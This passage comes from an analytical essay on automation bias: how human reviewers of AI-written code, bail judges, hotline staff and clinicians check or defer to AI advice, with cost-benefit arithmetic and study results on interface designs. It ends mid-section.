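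Review times are also little help in judging how carefully people check the code. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of this was waiting, since reading a pull request doesn't take 13 hours. The record doesn't include how long reviewers spent reading.

A follow-up on the same 400 reviewers weakens the case for habituation a little further. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 of their comments for signs of declining effort, such as less varied vocabulary, fewer references to specific code and fewer concrete requests. Although reviewers were writing fewer comments, none of the four measures showed a significant decline, and the average comment stayed at about 17.5 words. The reviewers could still have been skimming most pull requests and commenting properly on the few they read.

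Both results could be true, although Agarwal and colleagues present theirs as the opposite of this one. The studies barely overlap in time and measure different things. If a project started requiring human approval for every agent pull request, the share without review would fall sharply. But if the same few people had to provide all those approvals, each pull request might get less attention. The first study would then show oversight improving, and the second would show it getting worse.

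### What happens before a merge

Reviewers can also show that they examined the code by requesting changes or making them. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent pull requests to look for such changes. The agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback in 7.7% of them, and a reviewer changed the code directly in another 7.7%. They saw neither in 79.1%, and the rest were unclear.

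The average combines very different rates for different agents. Reviewers had visibly intervened in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex may have written better code, or it may have worked in projects with looser review habits. Reviewers may have merged code unchanged because it was fine or because they hadn't read it.

Rejections are also hard to interpret. Reviewers turned down 37% of the 9,799 pull requests in the study's main collection, but when Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejections, they found a visible fault in the agent's work in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% had causes such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. If that sample is typical, reviewers rejected about 13% of the agents' pull requests for an identifiable fault. Users refuse permission prompts less often than that, but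 this rate doesn't measure how many faults reviewers missed.

### AI reviewers can defer too

Many projects now have AI agents review code as well as write it. In the larger collection that Duma and colleagues studied, other agents were the only reviewers for 59% of the agent pull requests that received any review. These reviewers don't get bored, but they can also accept wrong information from their tools.

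In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), language models looked for security flaws in code, using notes from an automated code-analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. These notes reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could have been due to chance.

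The AI's omissions likewise misled the radiology readers in the Taib study more than its false alarms did. If a project adds an AI reviewer and it misses a flaw that the coding tool also missed, the human who merges the code may therefore wrongly take the review as confirmation that the code is sound.

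## Why do people stop checking, and when is that reasonable?

Human reviewers get bored and run short of time, which AI reviewers don't. But people may also stop checking for the sensible reason that it costs more than it saves. A check takes time whatever it turns up, and it helps only if the output is wrong and the check reveals the error. It therefore pays when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking finds the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the time and effort that checking takes.

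Suppose 1% of the letters from a drafting tool contain an error that costs $500. A reviewer finds 80% of these errors, and each check takes $3 worth of her time. Checking a letter saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $500, or $4, on average, so it is worth doing. If the vendor halves the error rate to 0.5%, the same check saves only $2 and is no longer worth doing. Checking breaks even at an error rate of $3 ÷ (0.8 × $500), or 0.75%.

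| | 1% wrong, all checked | 0.5% wrong, none checked |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking, per letter | $3.00 | $0 |
| Loss from errors that get through, per letter | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Total cost, per letter | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| Errors that get through, per 1,000 letters | 2 | 5 |

Stopping the checks is reasonable for someone who pays for both the reviewer and the mistakes. But without the checks, the people who receive the letters get more than twice as many errors as before, even though the tool is now twice as good.

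The calculation is very different for the invented caseworker. Suppose one in ten of her drafts is wrong, a wrong one costs the claimant $5,000, and she would catch 80% of the errors by spending an hour with each transcript. That hour would save claimants an average of $400, far more than it costs to employ her. It is understandable that she doesn't check, but on these figures the office is unreasonable to give her only ten minutes.

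The inequality also assumes p is known. But someone who stops checking stops learning about the error rate, and won't notice if a software update raises it. So an occasional check can be worthwhile even when the expected benefit for that letter doesn't justify the effort.

### When somebody else bears the loss

The reviewer rarely pays the whole $500. If she bears a share s of the loss, checking is worthwhile for her only when p × d × s × L > c. With a share of 10%, a check that saves $4 on average is worth 40 cents to her but takes $3 of her time. The error rate would have to exceed 7.5% for checking to be in her own interest.

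Many participants in the experiments described earlier, including Skitka's students and the testers who approved dangerous commands, bore almost none of the loss from their mistakes. Their failure to check may therefore reflect weak incentives as much as any quirk of attention.

People have even less reason to check when they share the job. If a colleague has already caught 80% of the errors, a second check with the same success rate saves only 80 cents per letter. Each reviewer can then reasonably skip the check, assuming the other is doing it, and if both skip it, nobody checks. This diffusion of responsibility may help explain why Skitka's pairs made as many errors as people working alone, although the copilots were also busy with another task.

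Advice can change who gets the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment to compare judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright finds this consistent with the recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. If a person released on bail then commits a crime, the judge can at least point out that the algorithm favoured release.

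Making decision-makers more accountable doesn't necessarily make them check more. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial barely changed. Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about one jailed needlessly, so judges under scrutiny had a reason to avoid the first mistake even if that meant making the second more often.

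### Attention, rarity and habit

People don't weigh the effort of checking against its benefits as neatly as the inequality suggests. In the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants had reason to watch the gauges much more closely when their automatic monitor missed more malfunctions, but they were about equally inattentive either way.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain such results mainly by attention. Their review found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. An operator who is steering has to respond every few seconds, but needs to act on an automatically monitored gauge only when something goes wrong. Shifting attention to the steering is reasonable up to a point, but people can do it without deciding how much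 monitoring to give up.

Rarity makes this worse, because people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this in a 2005 laboratory study of visual search. In a later luggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

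So p and d in the inequality fall together. With the $500 error, a check is worth $4.60 if the error appears in 1% of letters and the reviewer catches it 92% of the time. If it appears in 0.15% of letters and she catches it 27% of the time, the check is worth about 20 cents. The overall error rate may not show how rare a costly error is, since a tool might make some mistake in 3% of its drafts but omit a crucial document in only one per thousand.

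Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* defends people who put little effort into looking for rare things, using the example that nobody should spend much energy looking for lions in Minneapolis. That defence works when a miss does little harm. A missed bomb or tumour does so much harm that searching can be worthwhile even if the searcher almost never finds one, but the searcher's attention may still decline.

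Habituation is partly reasonable, because each harmless prompt is some evidence that the next will be harmless too. In Anthropic's study, testers who had seen 50 or more prompts refused the dangerous command less often than those who saw it early. But 50 harmless prompts are weak evidence about a rare danger. To be 95% confident that the drafting tool's error rate was below the break-even 0.75%, the reviewer would need to see about 400 letters in a row without an error. She would also have to check all 400 carefully, because she can't tell a letter with an error she missed from a correct one.

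Seeing the AI's answer first can make a check less effective. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment moved their estimates towards the AI's figure, and gave it more weight when they had only ten seconds. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, link this kind of reliance to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who starts by assuming a draft is right may read the file for passages that agree with it, which would lower d without saving time.

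Time pressure also raises c, because checking one file leaves less time for the next. Romeo and Conti summarise earlier reviews, which found that people were more likely to trust automation too much when its output was harder to verify. The inequality predicts less checking in those cases, but a person can skip a difficult check without believing that the output is correct. People who lack the time to check may come to trust the system more than they have reason to.

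### Why a better AI can get less effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to show how an improvement in AI can leave an organisation worse off. An employee has to choose among several projects. She finds out what they are worth with probability e, which depends on her effort, while the AI finds out with probability E at no extra cost. If she knows the answer, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise, she accepts the AI's recommendation if it has one. She chooses her effort so that:

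g′(e) = b(1 − βE)

The left-hand side is the burden of a little more effort. On the right-hand side, b is what her favourite project is worth to her, and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she gets from the AI's choice. As E rises, the right-hand side shrinks and she works less, because the AI is more likely to supply a choice if she learns nothing. If the AI makes the final decision instead, β drops out and her effort falls at least as far. Leaving the decision with her therefore preserves some effort but can't prevent the decline.

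Counting the organisation's best possible result as 1, its expected payoff when she decides is:

e·α + (1 − e)·E

Here α is the value to the organisation of the project the employee likes best. In the simplest version of the model, b is 1 and the cost of effort is e²/2, so her effort e equals 1 − βE, where E is the AI's chance of success. If α and β are both 0.9, an employee without AI always learns the answer and the organisation gets 0.9. With an AI that succeeds half the time, her effort falls to 0.55 and the organisation's payoff falls to 0.72. The organisation does better with the AI than without it only when E is above 0.9.

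Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer an AI less reliable than the best available, so that its employees keep making an effort. It might even choose an AI whose recommendations employees dislike, to give them a reason to find the answer themselves.

The example strongly favours the unaided employee, who never fails. If b is 0.5, she finds the answer only half the time on her own, and the organisation gets 0.45. The same mediocre AI cuts e from 0.5 to 0.275 but raises the organisation's payoff to 0.61. The model therefore gives good reason to expect less effort as AI improves, but whether that is harmful depends on how well people did without it.

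There is also little reason to think that making the tool worse on purpose would get people to check it more. If employees respond like the participants in the 1993 simulation, their employer might get all of the worse tool's extra errors without any extra checking.

### When the AI is more accurate than the person

Checking can do worse than waste time, because reviewers also change outputs that were right. Suppose the reviewer of the drafting tool wrongly alters 1% of the correct letters, and each of these mistakes also costs $500. On average, she causes $4.95 of harm per letter and prevents $4, before counting the cost of her time. To prevent more harm than she causes, she would have to spoil fewer than about 0.8% of the correct letters. This limit gets stricter as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors for her to find and more correct letters to spoil.

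The strongest argument for accepting nearly everything is that people who correct a consistently better AI make its performance worse. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen in medical tasks, such as diagnosis and choosing treatments, where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone. Among other evidence, they cite a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset of them. Medical Economics notes that two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI and that most of the evidence comes from simulated examinations, a limitation the authors acknowledge.

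John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but that doesn't answer the claim that human corrections make care worse.

The main evidence for that claim is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

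| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice helped people on average, but on tasks where the AI was better than people, the organisation would have done better by using the AI alone. More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person.

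One of these experiments used AI of the same accuracy in three tasks. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

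The participants who judged the hotel reviews could, in principle, have improved on the AI's 73% accuracy. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, both would have been wrong on only about 12% of the reviews, and someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 88%. The participants scored below the AI because they could not tell when to trust their own answer over the AI's. A person who is less accurate overall can therefore still be a useful checker, but only if they can tell when they are right and the AI is wrong.

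Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no chance to acquire it. The typical experiment lasted a single session of about 30 decisions and never revealed the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions that gave people this feedback. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure differed credibly from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its advice, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

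No experiment in the collection randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies with and without feedback may have differed in other ways that mattered. The result is also less encouraging for offices than it looks, because a caseworker who signs a wrong ruling may never find out, so her situation is much more like the experiments without feedback.

More recent medical reviews mostly support the accuracy argument. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance. But according to a Medical Economics account of a 52-study review, teams of clinicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that doctors working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone,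 and called the evidence preliminary. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a counterexample by Lam and colleagues, in which physicians' input improved AI diagnoses of complex cases.

Vaccaro's experiments all predate July 2023, and AI has improved greatly since, so adding a person probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks. Reasoning tests still cover only part of a doctor's work, as *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out.

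### What judges' overrides achieve

Human reviewers look worse in evidence from real decisions than in the laboratory averages. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations for release and more than half of those for detention, or 18% overall.

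A judge may depart from the algorithm because she thinks its prediction about a defendant is wrong, or because she wants to release more people. To rule out the second reason, the researchers compared each judge's results with the results of following the algorithm to release the same share of defendants. They measured the share of released defendants who then missed court or were arrested. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers used the results of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk to estimate how detained defendants at that level would have behaved.

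The judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The published version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* has the same 90% and 10% figures.

The better judges were about as experienced as the others, but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

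The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best ones and let only them override, even with an average of about 600 cases each. The judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes. A judge with time to question the defendant might do better, but might also form more misleading impressions.

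Results also differ between courts. The Dane County judge whom Ben-Michael and colleagues studied probably did some good by rejecting recommendations. The comparison by Angelova and colleagues holds the release rate fixed, so it can't settle how many people a city should jail. An algorithm may be better at ranking defendants by risk, but someone still has to decide how much risk justifies jailing a person who has not been convicted.

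### What the hotline staff could see

Hotline staff in Allegheny County did better when their tool malfunctioned. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff decisions from before the risk score was introduced in August 2016 until the end of 2017. A software fault had made some of the score's inputs register as zero. When the software estimated a high enough risk that a child would enter foster care, it labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

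Staff investigated only 66% of the calls with that label. The rate was modestly lower, at 57%, for calls labeled by mistake, where the correct score would not have triggered the label. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway.

Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The extra investigations therefore seem justified.

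Staff evidently used the score to some extent. Among calls whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. This rise matters because staff who ignored the score completely would also have appeared to correct its errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the staff's success partly to their access to the call itself and the county's records, which included the correct version of some of the history that the software was reading as zero. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. In the inequality, d was high and c was low.

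The study gives a good reason not to remove people altogether, but it doesn't refute the accuracy argument. It counted a score as an error if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data. Staff could catch many of these errors without being more accurate than the model when it worked properly. Human review can therefore be valuable when the model malfunctions, even though the same reviewer may do harm by routinely second-guessing it the rest of the time.

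People can also have good reasons not to follow an accurate score. The hotline score estimated risk, but staff also had to consider recent investigations and whether the agency had anyone to send. A doctor may know that a patient would rather live with a symptom than take another drug. In such cases, the recommended action can be wrong even when the prediction is right.

### Losing the ability to check

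De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that hotline staff who start after the tool arrives may never learn to read the records without a score. Accepting accurate advice can therefore be reasonable today and still leave nobody able to recognise bad advice in ten years.

The inequality shows how losing practice at checking could lead people to check even less. At the drafting tool's original error rate of 1%, checking pays for a reviewer who finds 80% of the errors. If lack of practice reduces that to 50%, the check is worth only $2.50, less than its $3 cost. She then has a good reason to stop, which leaves her with even less practice. The break-even error rate rises from 0.75% to 1.2%, so the tool's error rate could rise from 1% to 1.2% before checking paid again.

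Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators' manual skills would fade. The best-known recent example comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. According to Medical Economics, researchers have documented a loss of proficiency among doctors exposed to the AI. Showing that the AI caused such a loss is difficult. If a clinic's doctors find fewer growths without AI after the clinic introduces it, they may have lost skill, but they may also be seeing different patients, working faster, or saving the AI for examinations where they expect to find something. A comparison group of doctors who had never used the AI would help, and a trial that randomly assigned some doctors to regular unaided practice would be better.

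Even if a loss of skill were proven, the right response would still be open to debate. Emanuel and colleagues treat it as one more reason to expect that AI alone will overtake doctors working with AI. They have a point if the skill will never be needed again. In chess, for example, human players no longer improve the strongest programs' moves, so the programs play just as well without them.

Medicine and benefits offices are not in that position yet. Software fails, as it did in Allegheny County, and somebody has to handle the cases it can't. An audit also needs specialists who can decide cases without seeing the AI's answer. If every specialist has learned the job from the tool's drafts, their independent answers may repeat its mistakes, and the audit will miss those mistakes.

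The reviewer has little incentive to prevent this herself, because practising without the tool makes her slower today, while the benefit comes years later and mostly to other people. The office could set aside some cases for staff to decide unaided. Those decisions would be slower and perhaps worse, so the office should choose cases where a second person can correct a mistake before it affects anyone.

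## Which interface designs keep people deciding?

Unaided practice may preserve skills, but staff will still handle most cases with the AI's advice on the screen. Designers can change when the advice appears, what comes with it and how much work it takes to disagree. Under the inequality for when checking is worthwhile, a good design reduces the effort of a check or raises the chance that it finds the error. Many designs only make people more or less willing to follow the AI, so they reduce one kind of mistake, accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice, but increase the other.

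### Making people think before they see the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the founding experiment on cognitive forcing for AI advice, analysed the choices of 199 people recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

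| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people accept wrong advice a quarter less often. It did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions, and when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than they would have without it.

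The AI was wrong on three of every 12 questions, so the table implies that when it was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. This rough estimate suggests that forcing also made people less willing to follow good advice. The two effects roughly cancelled out in this experiment. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and these rates stayed the same, forcing would lower accuracy by about four percentage points.

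The three forcing designs did about equally well, and participants found them more complex than the ordinary ones. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy mental effort. That was true for choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement. But when the AI was wrong, the share of people who removed the right ingredient rose by 21 percentage points among those who enjoy effort and by 17 among the rest, so the difference between the groups may be smaller than the first result suggests.

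### Doctors who judged first and changed their minds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) found no benefit from forcing people to answer before they see the AI's answer. In the trial, 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them all physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

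The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had scripted its answers to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten to 58% on the last ten. On those last ten, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, and people who saw its answer first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, chance could explain that gap, but nothing in the results suggests that judging first helped.

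The participants may have been unable to hear what was wrong. Recording an answer first can't help people who are unable to see the error, because their first answer will be no better than the AI's. The caseworker without a transcript, for example, could write down her view of the claim before opening the draft, but she still wouldn't know about the document that the draft left out.

In the heart-sound trial, though, participants who judged first gave first answers that stayed about equally accurate throughout, and in the last three blocks these were more accurate than their final ones. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and only two answers were possible, so it contradicted every correct first answer, and participants often switched to the wrong one.

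This was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.80 × 0.04, or 3.2%, of cases. The reverse happens in 0.20 × 0.96, or 19.2%. So when the two disagree, the AI is right about 86% of the time, and a doctor who knows this should usually accept the AI's answer.

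The participants mistakenly kept believing the 96% figure despite evidence against it. By the same arithmetic, a doctor should disagree on about 22% of recordings with an AI that is 96% accurate, but on 80% with an AI that is always wrong. In the last block, the researchers even paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. Yet only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly.

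People working through one case at a time can miss such a pattern. Software that stores both answers could count the disagreements and alert someone if the number doubles. First answers may therefore be more useful for detecting a failing tool than for stopping individual errors, although the trial did not test this. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a hurried doctor to notice malfunctions. They add that judging first may help doctors keep their skills.

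### Who should go first?

Forcing people to answer first also delays good advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having physicians answer before seeing the AI's advice with having them answer after. The 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs, list agreements and disagreements, and criticise each diagnosis.

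Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first, using only ordinary reference sources, scored 75% initially and 82% after revising. The three-point difference in final scores was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

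Physicians who worked on a case before using the AI also took longer, and their scores were, if anything, slightly lower. They spent about 12 minutes on a case, 15% more than the ten and a half minutes for those who started with the AI. These times exclude six physicians who did not follow the procedure.

One reason may be that the physicians influenced the AI. They pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and its list of diagnoses then contained all three of theirs in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI worked from the case alone. This influence makes the AI less useful as a second opinion. Designers can avoid it by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

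The AI alone averaged 87% on these cases, so physicians who relied on it usually did better. Everett and colleagues don't report separately how the two orders compared when the AI was wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They found that when the AI's advice was wrong, both lay people and primary care physicians did worse if they saw it before judging for themselves.

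These findings are compatible. Showing the AI's advice first makes people follow it more, which helps when the AI is usually better than they are and its mistakes aren't much worse than theirs. Having people answer first makes more sense when they know things the AI doesn't, or when a wrong answer from the AI would be unusually harmful.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

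It seems natural that people would catch more errors if the AI explained its reasoning. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations instead made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. The skin study by Xu and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, shows the same pattern in detail. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI that was right about ten of them. The table gives the change in accuracy with the AI, in percentage points:

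| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| A heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that most improved people's accuracy when the AI was right also reduced it most when the AI was wrong. Written explanations, generated by a language model, still gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. Based on these figures, they would do no better than a bare answer only if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time. They improved accuracy by persuading people and did not make them better at spotting errors. Even poor written explanations persuaded people when the AI was right.

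Physicians seemed much harder to mislead. The same study had 153 primary care physicians name skin diseases from photographs. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study, reports that wrong advice did not mislead them and that they did best when the AI gave an answer without an explanation.

This comparison somewhat overstates how well the physicians resisted wrong advice. Lay people chose between two answers, while physicians had to name a disease from hundreds of possibilities. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose. They could have copied many of the AI's mistakes without a large fall in accuracy, because they would often have been replacing one wrong answer with another. Comparing the physicians with the 320 medical students who did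 the same task gives better evidence that experience helps. According to Columbia DBMI, the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced physicians did.

Results from other medical studies vary. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7% when the advice came with explanations. But 20 of them did worse with the explanations, and the averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

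*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats checking an AI as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit, much like the inequality. When the task was hard, people used the explanations to check the AI and relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw only its predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied on the AI more. Participants also gave up some of their pay to have an AI with clearer explanations.

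If an AI explains in a paragraph why a mole looks cancerous, a lay person has another claim to believe and no easy way to test it. If a drafted ruling links each finding to the transcript passage behind it, a reviewer can check a finding in seconds. Those links would help her catch a misquotation but not an omission. To help her find omissions, the software could list the documents in the file that the draft did not use, though the list wouldn't show whether any of them mattered.

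Jovchevski and colleagues propose something similar, which they call epistemic friction. One of their two tools presents "defeaters", the philosophers' term for reasons to doubt a conclusion. The other, a "reflection machine", encourages users to reflect on their decision. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental. Defeaters would at least give the reviewer a reason to look for contrary evidence, which an explanation in favour of the draft does not.

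### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence figure is easier to read than an explanation, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Buçinca and colleagues tested an ordinary design that told participants how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain. Those participants did no better than people who saw only the explanation. In the skin study, lay people who saw only the AI's confidence still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

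A confidence score can help only if it is lower when the AI is wrong and the user can act on it. A doctor who reads "60% confident" and has no further test to run may have no better option than to follow the advice. An average such as the 96% in the heart-sound trial is riskier, because it doesn't show how reliable the AI is in the case at hand and can go out of date.

Software can highlight the words in a draft or piece of code that have the lowest confidence scores. This should make checking easier by showing readers where to start, such as a doubtful date or drug name. But highlighting can't mark what the draft has left out. Readers may also assume that unmarked text is safe, as the radiology readers in the Taib study seem to have done with areas the AI did not mark. Highlighting tools therefore need to be tested on the errors they miss as well as those they catch.

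### Withholding advice that is probably wrong

A designer might go further and hide the AI's answer whenever it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 hospital clinicians. The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or a combination of these. An AI scored each condition from 0 to 100.

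Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the scores. For the other, the researchers replaced the wrong ones with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The results below cover only the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
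| Treated when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. They had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient, so they had not just forgotten the one with the missing score. They may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that a withheld score didn't show whether the AI had predicted it. Or the remaining scores may have drawn their attention to other causes.

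The result is discouraging because the researchers tested withholding under unusually favorable conditions. They used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and about 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. A real system would have to predict which scores were wrong without knowing the diagnoses. If it could do that as accurately on yes-or-no questions, reversing the suspect answers would work better than hiding them.

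Experience with decision-support software may reduce the problem. The 78 clinicians who had used it before missed only slightly more treatments whose scores were withheld than they did without AI, while the others' miss rate rose by 13 points. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study wasn't designed to compare the two groups.

Hiding all the scores for a patient, instead of one or two, might stop clinicians from drawing conclusions from the missing ones. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation study in which people saw either all of the AI's advice or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong advice. But the user also loses any correct advice the AI had about that case.

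### What it costs to disagree

All these designs change what people know when they decide, but people also respond to how much work each choice takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) gave 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. For each table, participants saw a figure supposedly extracted by an AI and judged whether it was correct. Half could reject a figure with a click, while the others also had to type the right one.

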